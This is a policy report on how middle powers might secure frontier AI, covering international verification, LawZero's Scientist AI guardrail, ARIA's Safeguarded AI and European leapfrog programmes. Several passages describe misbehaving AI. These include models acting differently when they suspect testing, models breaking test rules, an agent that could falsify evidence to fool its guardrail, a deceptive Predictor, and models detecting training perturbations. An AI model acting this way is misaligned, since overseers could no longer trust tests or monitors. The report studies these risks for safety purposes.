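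Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the UK should be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI, and that this would be the main focus of its G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Chatham House also argues that the UK should seek a leading role on AI security while helping middle powers coordinate.

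China has reason to doubt British neutrality. AISI assessed a Chinese model jointly with an American agency, its interim director until this year came from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and the White House has shown it can interrupt the institute's access to American models. Singapore may be easier for both China and the United States to accept. It has already brought together researchers from both countries and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research, an agreement the Astralis Foundation cites as the Singapore Consensus. Singapore could use AISI's published testing software, but it would need many more specialists to examine frontier models for both countries.

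The United States might not let any outsider inspect its models. If it hesitated to show unreleased models to one of its closest allies, it would be unlikely to show them more readily to a country that also inspected for China. Theft would also make verification harder, because an inspector who counted only the models a state had trained would miss any it had stolen. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

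A neutral evaluator would also face the problem AISI measured in December, that models that suspect they are being tested may not behave as they do outside the test. An agreement limiting the chips or electricity used for training would be easier to check than one limiting what models may do. Its inspectors would need access to data centres, and experience in testing models would only partly prepare them for that work.

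## LawZero and Safeguarded AI: paying for more reliable models

Testing can find faults in an AI model, but it cannot prove that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which was tested for months before its release but had its safeguards bypassed by users within a day. The paper compares AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but failures fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as the theory improved. It calls for developers of powerful AI to provide a similar numerical assurance that a system will not do serious harm.

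LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is designing a model that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is building tools to prove mathematically that software and control systems behave as they should. Either could help a country that buys its AI abroad to restrain a foreign model or check its work without the developer's cooperation, though neither would help if the supplier withdrew the model.

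### Prediction without goals

Most large developers are building agents, which plan and act for a user, and train them partly by trial and feedback. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio compared this training to growing a plant or an animal, because developers can steer the result but not fully control it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the usual training can give a model goals nobody intended, because the model first learns to imitate text by people who want things, and developers then reward it for answers that people like.

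LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor, which takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to stop it from acquiring goals.

One is that the training data treats text as claims. If a blogger claims that a medicine is dangerous, the data records only that the blogger made the claim. The Predictor has to judge whether the medicine is dangerous by finding the probability that best explains all the evidence, including why the blogger wrote the post. Only direct measurements, computations and proofs count as established facts.

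The other is what Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Training rewards the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after someone acts on its answers. Developers who reward a chatbot for pleasing its users may teach it to tell a sick person not to worry, whereas the Predictor is not rewarded for reassuring a patient. It can still predict what would happen if the patient believed that reassurance, because it can predict the effects of answers as it does other events.

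*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, uses Bayes' rule to weigh competing explanations:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

The probability of a theory T given data D depends on how well T predicts D, P(D | T), and on T's starting probability, P(T), which is higher for simpler theories. The Predictor is meant to consider several theories and weight each one by its probability when it answers.

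### How a guardrail would block an action

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to supervise other companies' agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The Predictor would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent wants to restart a server to install a security update, and nobody has told it what the server does. The hospital has set the threshold at 1 per cent. The Predictor considers three explanations, with these invented figures:

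| What the server does | Probability | Chance that a restart does harm | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it is a spare) | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Books appointments | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| Monitors patients | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |

The contributions add up to a risk of 1.69 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the restart. The least likely explanation accounts for about 70 per cent of that risk. A system that used only the most likely explanation would have estimated a 0.1 per cent risk and gone ahead with the restart.

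The agent then finds that the hospital's inventory lists the server as a spare. Suppose the inventory correctly lists 95 per cent of spares but also wrongly lists 5 per cent of other machines as spares. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the server is a spare rises to 99.4 per cent, and the probability that it monitors patients falls to about 0.12 per cent. The estimated risk falls to 0.19 per cent, so the guardrail allows the restart.

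A fixed threshold ignores the danger of doing nothing, since an unpatched server invites attack. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare the action with abstaining. They use the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), and block an action when

log(odds if the agent acts) − log(odds if it abstains) > α

where α is the chosen limit. If leaving the server alone carries a 0.5 per cent risk, the restart at first makes the odds of harm about 3.4 times as high. A hospital that tolerated no more than a doubling would block it. After the inventory check, the restart is safer than doing nothing.

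### When the estimate is wrong

The inventory could be out of date. If the server does monitor patients, the guardrail has approved a restart with a 60 per cent chance of doing harm. An agent able to edit the inventory could also create the error itself, which is a realistic worry because AISI has caught models breaking the rules of its tests. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial inputs to future work. Their guarantee also concerns what the available evidence supports, which may differ from the truth.

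*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) offers a more cautious calculation. For any small number δ, the true chance of harm is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

the largest value, over all theories, of P(theory | evidence) × P(harm | theory), divided by δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the starting probability of whichever theory is in fact true. The hospital doesn't know which one that is, so to be safe it should use the smallest starting probability it takes seriously, here the 2 per cent for patient monitoring. After the inventory check, the largest product is about 0.1 per cent. With δ at 10 per cent, the hospital divides this by 0.1 × 0.02 and gets a limit of about 50 per cent. That is far above its threshold, so the agent would have to wait for better evidence, or for a nurse to go and look.

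The cautious rule would have prevented the accident, but it would also block many harmless restarts. A hospital that found the rule too obstructive would probably loosen it.

A guardrail also has to understand what the agent is planning. Bengio said at LawZero's launch that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that training one would take resources on the same scale as training a frontier model, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero's launch funding of $30 million fell far short of that, at about 6 per cent of what Abecassis and colleagues estimate the leading training run cost in 2025. Bengio hoped that a small demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the rest. A pause in AI development would also make a guardrail easier to build, and Bengio wants companies to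 stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

### Whether the Predictor could itself deceive

A guardrail is worse than useless if it deliberately approves harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that do equally well in training, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training made them up to a thousand times more common, the limit on their share would be one in a million.

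The proof is reassuring only to the extent that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a Predictor would have to underestimate danger consistently, across many questions, to cause a large and difficult harm, and very few would do so by chance. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards the effects of an answer. LawZero has not yet built the system, and Bengio and colleagues give no measured value for either number.

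The theorem also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors. At the hospital, one honest mistake would be enough to cause harm, so a Scientist AI could meet every condition of the theorem and still approve the wrong restart. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude such mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

They admit that a Predictor might hold knowledge it cannot put into words, which would make hidden aims harder to find. They argue that such aims would have to show up either in its stated explanations or in a pattern of errors that training penalises. How well this works depends on the software that separates claims from facts, and the paper gives only the requirements for that software.

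### LawZero's money, staff and results

LawZero had 15 staff when it launched in June 2025, and Bengio expected its $30 million to last about 18 months. The $30 million was more than twice the annual funding of Canada's national AI safety institute. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and planned to have 100 within a year.

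Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has praised LawZero and said the government intends to work with it. In July, LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, was still seeking federal money, partly to pay for compute. That month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of compute from Nvidia. A Canadian project to make foreign AI safer therefore relies partly on a donation from the American company that supplies most of the world's AI compute.

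LawZero's published work is mainly theory, along with some experiments on existing models. In one experiment on LawZero's list, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models as they read a particular sentence, either by switching off part of that activity, as some training methods do, or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two disturbances. A model might use such a signal to detect that it is in training and behave better then than it does later. The finding supports LawZero's worry about current models but doesn't show whether Scientist AI would do better.

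LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president there, told Patriquin that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their systems, and might eventually produce a complete alternative to ChatGPT.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, describe a different way to get a guarantee. It has three parts:

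- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's surroundings can behave.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

For example, an AI system might run the pump for a town's water tank, which holds 100 units. In the world model, the town uses between 2 and 5 units an hour. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or fall below 40 units. The system pumps in 5 units during any hour that starts with less than 50 units in the tank, and otherwise pumps nothing.

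The verifier checks two cases. If the hour starts with 50 units or more, the level falls by 2 to 5 units, so it cannot drop below 45. If the hour starts with less than 50, the level stays the same or rises by up to 3 units, so it cannot exceed 53. A tank that starts between 45 and 100 units will therefore stay in that range. This holds for every pattern of demand, while a tester could try only some of them. It also doesn't matter who wrote the pump's software, so a British water company could accept a controller from an American or Chinese model if it came with a proof that the company could check on its own computers.

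The proof is only as reliable as the world model. For example, if a fire brigade drew water and demand rose to 8 units an hour, a tank at 45 would be below 40 two hours later. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit and can include uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each time step, the guarantee holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a year, that minimum is about 42 per cent if the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 each hour, and about 99 per cent if it is 1 in a million.

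The specification might also leave out something important. The tank's specification doesn't cover water quality, so the verifier would approve a controller that filled it with contaminated water. The problem gets worse as a system's job becomes more general. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how to define "harmful" advice for a chatbot when the harm depends on countless facts about the user's life. They suggest several specifications, or simpler measures that stand in for harm. That can work for a pump, a firewall or a drug-dosing machine, but it seems much less promising for a general assistant, which is how most people use frontier models.

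### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI began with broader ambitions. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent run a system such as an electricity grid only within proven limits. Frontier models would help experts write the world models, search for proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. He hoped to beat existing methods in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, which would persuade governments and developers to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

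In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part just before applications for its main award closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without it, and that the programme would probably have rejected every applicant.

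Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million set aside for training models into tools for writing and checking proofs. She said this was partly because an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The original applications work also assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says rapid progress had disproved.

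That last reason is the most important for safety. A gatekeeper, like LawZero's guardrail, restrains only the people who choose to install it. A criminal running GLM-5.3 on rented machines would leave it out. Software proven secure against a certain kind of attack protects its users from that attack whichever model the attacker has, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

ARIA therefore turned to cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which software verified by mathematical proof withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But proofs used to take so much skilled labour that few organisations could afford them for large programs. ARIA is betting that AI can now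 do most of that work. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further call for projects, in which a separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses.

Safeguarded AI has £59 million and ends in late 2027. Its budget works out to about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of AISI's. The results so far are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the process. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, both listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, published work in April 2026 on building a stability proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts. Such methods could matter a great deal for power grids, which are too large to verify in one piece. The main test will be whether the cybersecurity projects can protect software in everyday use.

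### Whether buyers will pay for reliability

There is an economic argument for both programmes as well as a safety one. If businesses hold back from AI because they cannot trust it, a country that makes trustworthy AI could sell it to them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, makes this case for Europe. Its *Frontier AI initiative* argues that buyers adopt trustworthy systems at higher rates, and adds "26% according to Deloitte" in brackets. CFG does not explain whether this is the share of organisations that adopted such systems or an increase, or what it is being compared with. The figure is unverified and is not a sound basis for a revenue forecast.

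There is better evidence of the need. Andrew Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that the gap in trust is widening. People drive over bridges without worrying because engineers and inspectors are accountable for them, but AI has no similar system of accountability. Major insurers have hesitated to cover losses that AI causes. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

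It is less clear that customers will choose reliability over price and performance. Airbnb and other American companies use Chinese models even though the US government warns that the models may be insecure. The market may also be fairly small. The market research firm Precedence Research expects worldwide sales of products for managing AI trust, risk and security to grow nearly sixfold to $21 billion by 2035. That is about what Abecassis and colleagues expect the computing cluster for a single leading training run to cost in 2028. Sales on this scale could support many companies like LawZero, but not a national frontier developer.

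Reliable systems may also be less capable. Dalrymple planned to answer this objection by training a verified controller that outperformed its unverified rivals, but ARIA cancelled the plan before anyone could try. His hopes for early profits were modest, and he thought gatekeepers might appeal to countries if they delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Scientist AI has a similar problem because a Predictor cannot do an agent's work, so the hospital would have to pay for both the agent and an equally smart guardrail.

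The objection is weaker where the alternative is no AI at all, or a person checking every step. Ammann argues that verified systems could work faster and on a larger scale than human teams in such settings. A grid operator cannot accept an unexplained failure, however capable the system is on average. More reliable models are therefore most likely to find buyers in power, transport, medicine and defence, where customers already pay for certified equipment.

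### Whether American companies would take the market

Middle powers have the advantage of strong researchers, and CFG argues that a public non-profit can take on risky research because it is under less pressure to release products. But American developers also want to sell reliable models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business all support AISI's Alignment Project, so they can already follow much of the British-funded research closely. They could add a good method to products that have far more customers.

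ARIA makes it easy for frontier companies to use the programme's tools by releasing them as open source by default, and Dalrymple expects those companies to train their next models on them. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that, across all its programmes, ARIA does not normally take shares or intellectual property in the companies it funds. An ARIA spokesperson replied that more than 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams in the UK, and that contracts with foreign organisations ensure that benefits flow back.

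Ramadori would welcome copying by rivals. He told Patriquin that if their models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles". He is right about safety, since a Canadian hospital would be better off if the American model it already used became more trustworthy. But Canada would gain no market share and no control over the model. A government that wants both safety and an industry should therefore judge the investment separately on each, and the safety case is stronger.

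Some benefits would be harder to copy. A verified model of the British power grid needs knowledge that British engineers hold, and Ammann allows application projects to keep some of their work private. Britain would also need its own people to judge whether a specification was adequate. Even if the American developer proved that its controller met the specification, the grid's operator would still have to notice anything the specification left out.

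Governments could also create demand for more reliable models. *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Bengio wants Canada and its allies to build safer AI together, and that he would require developers to have independent auditors or insurers assess their products. A middle power could start by refusing to buy control software for power stations or hospitals without a safety proof that its own experts can check. This rule would apply to American and domestic suppliers alike, and it would improve safety even if an American company won every contract.

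## Europe's Frontier AI Initiative and bets on a different method

ARIA stopped paying for model training partly because frontier companies were advancing faster than it had expected. Other European agencies accept that they cannot outspend those companies, but still want to fund model-building. They hope to leapfrog the leaders, which means overtaking them with a new technical method instead of catching up through the existing one. The existing method trains very large neural networks on text and then on practice tasks, and it improves with more compute, more data and steady refinement.

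A successful leapfrog would give a European country a frontier developer subject to its own laws. No foreign government could then switch off the country's best model by sending a letter, and regulators could inspect the developer's laboratory without asking the US government for permission.

### What Europe has started

The European Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, and France and Germany promoted it at a summit in Berlin on 18 November. Hassel and Kitsch (2025) complained in *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* that the summit treated sovereignty as a question of how much Europe could build instead of what it could control. According to CFG, the initiative's founders wanted it to launch in the first quarter of 2026 and to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. It would hand promising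 work to companies once private investors were ready to fund it.

By December 2026 the initiative had produced meetings and a report. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, which were published on 15 July. The experts ranked computing power and energy as the most urgent needs for the next two years, and warned that the next one to two years could be decisive. Only some wanted public money for "high-risk, high-return bets", which included work on the current method. The Commission named no lab, director or budget, and said it would next sort the recommendations by priority. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

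The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge has moved faster, but it is an attempt to catch up. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offered one project up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of Europe's public supercomputers for a year, to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, a seventh as many as Kimi K3 has. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

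Germany is running the clearest leapfrog programme. In May 2026, SPRIND, its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, opened applications for Next Frontier AI, a €125 million competition to create three European frontier labs. Teams from anywhere in Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, could apply, but SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) ruled out improvements to existing designs. Applicants had to promise at least a tenfold gain on an essential measure, such as how much data or energy a system needs or how well it keeps learning (SPRIND, 2026).

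An international jury of researchers, founders and investors picked ten teams, which SPRIND announced on 17 July. Several are building world models, which learn to simulate how physical surroundings behave so that a robot can use the simulation to plan. Another trains a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text, to make language models much more efficient. Each team gets up to €3 million in a first stage that runs until February 2027. Up to six then receive another €8 million each, and up to three another €15.5 million each. When the competition ends in autumn 2028, SPRIND will help the winners raise about €1 billion each from outside the competition's budget. SPRIND runs a separate competition for robotics, with up to €90 million for up to 15 teams over three years.

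Private investors are making larger bets of this kind. AMI Labs in Paris and two London companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, have together raised about $2.75 billion, roughly nineteen times SPRIND's whole budget. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition, says Europe needs thirty such companies, mostly European-owned.

### What a leapfrog needs

Three conditions have to hold at once:

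- The existing method slows or stalls. Otherwise newcomers are chasing rivals who keep getting further away.
- The new method proves itself at modest scale, because its inventors cannot afford a giant training run to find out whether it works.
- The leaders cannot quickly copy it and run it on their much greater compute.

### Is the existing method slowing down?

In February 2026, *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), cited leading experts who thought the current pattern of AI development might soon reach its limits. But since then, general-purpose models have shown no visible stall that a different method could exploit. OpenAI's models went from failing AISI's Zero Energy test, which measures software skills, to passing it within about two months. Progress may be slower in robotics, where the leaders have less suitable data.

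Steady algorithmic progress also erodes the advantage SPRIND is paying for. At the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the compute needed for a given result would fall eightfold over the competition's 24 months, so a team that used a tenth of the compute needed in July 2026 would finish barely ahead of the trend. SPRIND seems aware of this, since it asks for systems that surpass both today's and those the leading labs will release in the coming months. A tenfold gain would keep its value longer if it came in something the leaders are not improving, such as learning from each interaction, or if it could be added to their refinements.

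### Does it work at modest scale?

History is more encouraging here, because small teams have found new methods with equipment that a university department could buy. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognised images far better than its rivals, on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. Five years later a team at Google trained the largest version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight chips in three and a half days and beat the best existing results in translation.

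However, networks of both kinds improved as people made them larger, and within a few years the best ones needed far more chips than a university could afford. ECFR argues that any successor, even a cheaper one, would also have to be scaled up, so middle powers would still need to pool compute and data. SPRIND's top award of €26.5 million may be enough to show that an idea works, but it is less than half a per cent of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost in 2028.

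The EU's planned "gigafactories", large public-private data centres for AI, could fill part of this gap. According to Brookings, the Commission opened a tender on 30 July for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission expects the first to open around the middle of 2028, only months before SPRIND names its winners, so a delay would leave those winners renting American computers just as they needed to grow. Nobody can yet judge whether any of the ten methods works, and the jury will first review them after the opening stage ends in February.

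### Could the leaders copy it?

This looks like the hardest condition to meet, because the companies with the most compute have profited from methods they did not invent. Google bought the AlexNet team's company in 2013, so Canada's breakthrough strengthened an American developer. Google later published the transformer, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on that design within about a year.

A European lab could try to keep its method secret, but researchers change jobs and could take the method with them. Several of SPRIND's finalists have founders who used to work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The method could also be stolen, and CFG warns that the Frontier AI Initiative would be an attractive target for espionage and would need strong security from the start.

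SPRIND takes no shares in its teams, which it presents as a way to leave founders in control. But founders can sell their companies, as DeepMind's did, and the German state would have no vote as a shareholder. Germany and Britain can review foreign takeovers of AI companies on security grounds, but a review does not stop an American developer from hiring the staff. A planned EU fund might help by buying stakes. Its target is €50 billion for AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies, according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). The fund has no fixed budget yet and would not start until 2028, according to CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum to Close Gap*.

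A lab is best protected from copying if its method depends on something the leaders lack. Daniele Pucci, who runs the robotics company Generative Bionics, argues that physical AI needs data about force, position, temperature and contact between machines and people, and that European industry has been generating it for decades (Bracy, *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*). An American company that copied the algorithm would still have to persuade a German factory to share its data.

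### Why DeepSeek was not a leapfrog

People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a challenger can overtake richer rivals. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of its V3 model used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek saved compute by doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision and by building the model as a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each word or word fragment.

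These are refinements of the existing method. They let DeepSeek come close to a level that others had already reached, for much less money, but DeepSeek published them, so the leaders could use them on far more chips. A middle power that copied DeepSeek would get a useful, cheaper fallback but no lead. The EUROPA consortium will probably end up in the same position, since the Commission encouraged applicants to use the same mixture-of-experts design.

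### Taiwan, China and Japan

Supporters of large public bets can cite two good precedents. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment point out that Taiwan would be worse off today without its early investment in semiconductors, and China without its spending on electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s.

Taiwan began in 1976, when a government institute licensed an outdated chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. When TSMC opened in 1987, the government put up nearly half the capital, and the Dutch company Philips contributed more than a quarter along with its technology. TSMC's new idea was its business model of making only chips that other companies had designed, so customers could trust it with their plans. It took about thirty years to overtake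 Intel in manufacturing.

China's electric vehicles are closer to a true leapfrog. Foreign carmakers' century of experience with engines was of little use in making batteries, and China already had companies that made batteries for phones. The state subsidised buyers, ordered electric buses and taxis, and for several years in effect reserved subsidies for cars with approved, mostly Chinese, batteries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that the support came to more than $230 billion between 2009 and 2023. Some of it was lost to fraud or went to companies that failed.

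The comparison with AI is flawed because most new AI methods would still use American developers' main assets, which are chips, data centres and engineers. To leapfrog them as China did in electric cars, Europe would need a method that made their data centres as irrelevant as engine plants are to electric cars. None of the approaches SPRIND describes clearly does that, though robotics comes closest because it depends so much on machines and factory data.

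Japan made a public bet on a different kind of AI in 1982, and it failed. The Fifth Generation project spent roughly $400 million over ten years on special parallel computers that would reason from facts and logical rules. Its engineers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted the special ones. The main danger for SPRIND's teams is also that the existing method will keep improving.

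### What a leapfrog would do for safety

AI built with a new method might be easier to check than a large language model, and LawZero designed its Scientist AI with that aim. A world model could in principle let an inspector see a predicted accident before a robot moves. A learned simulation would still consist of learned numbers, though, rather than written equations like those in the water-tank example. CFG wants the Frontier AI Initiative to make interpretable and robust systems its mission, and the OECD describes safety testing as part of the plan.

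SPRIND's entry rule, by contrast, rewards performance. Some of the work SPRIND funds could make oversight harder. One approach adapts a system's world model in real time with every interaction, so the system a hospital uses in March may behave differently from the one testers approved in January. AISI's pre-release tests and the audit rights an army might negotiate both rely on the model staying the same between updates. A method that does not reason in words would also leave monitors without the written reasoning they now read.

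The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is based on the number of operations used in training, so a method that needed a hundredth of the compute could produce an equally dangerous model far below the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but only if someone notices it. If the method's details leaked, its low compute requirement would also put it within reach of criminals.

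A middle power can prepare for this without choosing one lab or method to back. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the British research centre CETaS urged the government to set up a permanent team to watch for new kinds of AI and assess what they mean for national security, and to build secure sandboxes for testing them. Such a team would be useful whether the breakthrough came from Leipzig, Montreal or Shenzhen. If it came from a European lab, regulators could also require containment during testing, which the EU cannot require of a lab in California.

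### Brookings' case for regulated industry

A less risky version of the same ambition is to specialise in physical and industrial AI instead of trying to beat the leaders at general-purpose AI. Brookings thinks this is middle powers' most realistic opening, as American platforms are less entrenched there. But China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 2 million in use, some 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to concentrate on power grids, water systems, hospitals, railways, ports and telecommunications rather than compete on price. In those sectors, a regulator or insurer may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

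This strategy does not need a new method, so none of the three conditions has to hold. Companies could adapt an American or Chinese open-weight model where that is cheap and secure. Their advantage would come from operating data, reliability and legal control. Brookings suggests starting with Japan's Noetra project, which 44 companies and organisations have backed. Competing manufacturers could train a shared model through federated training, in which each factory trains on its own data and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model. Noetra plans a first broad model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030.

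Brookings recommends relying more on public purchasing than on grants. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, 200 times the public money available for gigafactories. Brookings attributes Airbus's success to having one company responsible for delivery and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X, a European plan to link up cloud providers, had an association but little capital, and no one was required to deliver a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. By this standard, the Frontier AI Initiative still looks more like Gaia-X than Airbus.

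The Commission is moving towards a mix of both approaches. On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, its envoy for industrial AI, proposed programmes for health, transport, manufacturing, farming, defence and robotics, along with European world models and stronger frontier models, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026). He also wants Europe's share of world AI compute to rise from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. Because the world total is growing, Europe would need to far more than triple its current capacity. Snabe chairs Siemens, which sells factory automation and would gain from such a policy. His proposals do not bind the Commission, which will review progress in March 2027.

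The industrial strategy offers a smaller but more dependable safety gain than trying to overtake the leading AI developers with a different method. If a grid operator can keep its control software running, change suppliers and let its own regulator examine the system, an order from a foreign government cannot cut off the electricity. The operator would still need foreign chips and face attackers with the newest hacking models.

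Although the initiative's aim is relatively modest, Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. European and national programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions. Public purchasing could narrow the gap only if governments committed to buying. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would let public bodies weigh criteria other than price, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many decisions. A hospital with a tight budget, for example, could still choose a cheaper foreign system.

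## The proposal for a shared frontier lab

Brookings would leave the race for the best general-purpose model to American and Chinese developers. Supporters of a shared lab want middle powers to spend a comparable sum on joining that race. Their governments would pool money, chips and researchers to train frontier models that no foreign government could switch off. Unlike SPRIND's teams, the lab would not have to leapfrog the leaders to succeed.

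Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy experts, made the case for a shared frontier lab in a memo that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. In June 2026, days after the US order that shut off Fable 5, Anton Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* that the lab would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a country to get frontier AI:

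| Option | Distance from the frontier | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | The supplier can deny service | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Run open-weight models | More than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Fund a national champion | Behind, because each country works alone | Partial, and foreigners may own much of the company | High for each country |
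| Build a lab together | At or near the frontier, if members pool resources and choose their bets well | Members govern the lab and have guaranteed access | Shared |

They reject closed models because a supplier can restrict them, as the United States did seven months later. They expect open-weight models to fall further behind once the models are dangerous enough for security agencies to press developers not to release them. The evidence since then is mixed. China has proposed export licences for its largest models, but Zhipu has published a model that apparently matches some of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. National champions would cost too much, because each country would pay for the same infrastructure.

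The comparison unfairly favors the shared lab because it sets what the lab might achieve against what the other options already deliver. It also leaves out combinations, such as a closed service with an open-weight model as backup, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

The case for pooling compute is that training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion, so ten equal partners would each pay a tenth. The compute that a country needs to run the model grows with its number of users, so each member can provide its own.

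Abecassis and colleagues want to start with Europe's public supercomputers, including Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips. They counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the Commission now expects the first to open around the middle of 2028. Data centres in different countries can share some training work over a network, but large clusters perform better, so the lab would have a few core sites and not every member would host one.

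The lab would use high salaries and a public mission to bring researchers home. The blueprint's figure of 87 out of 100 top researchers includes everyone from a country other than the United States or China, wherever they work now, so many would have to leave American jobs. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips, partly because it has too few leading researchers.

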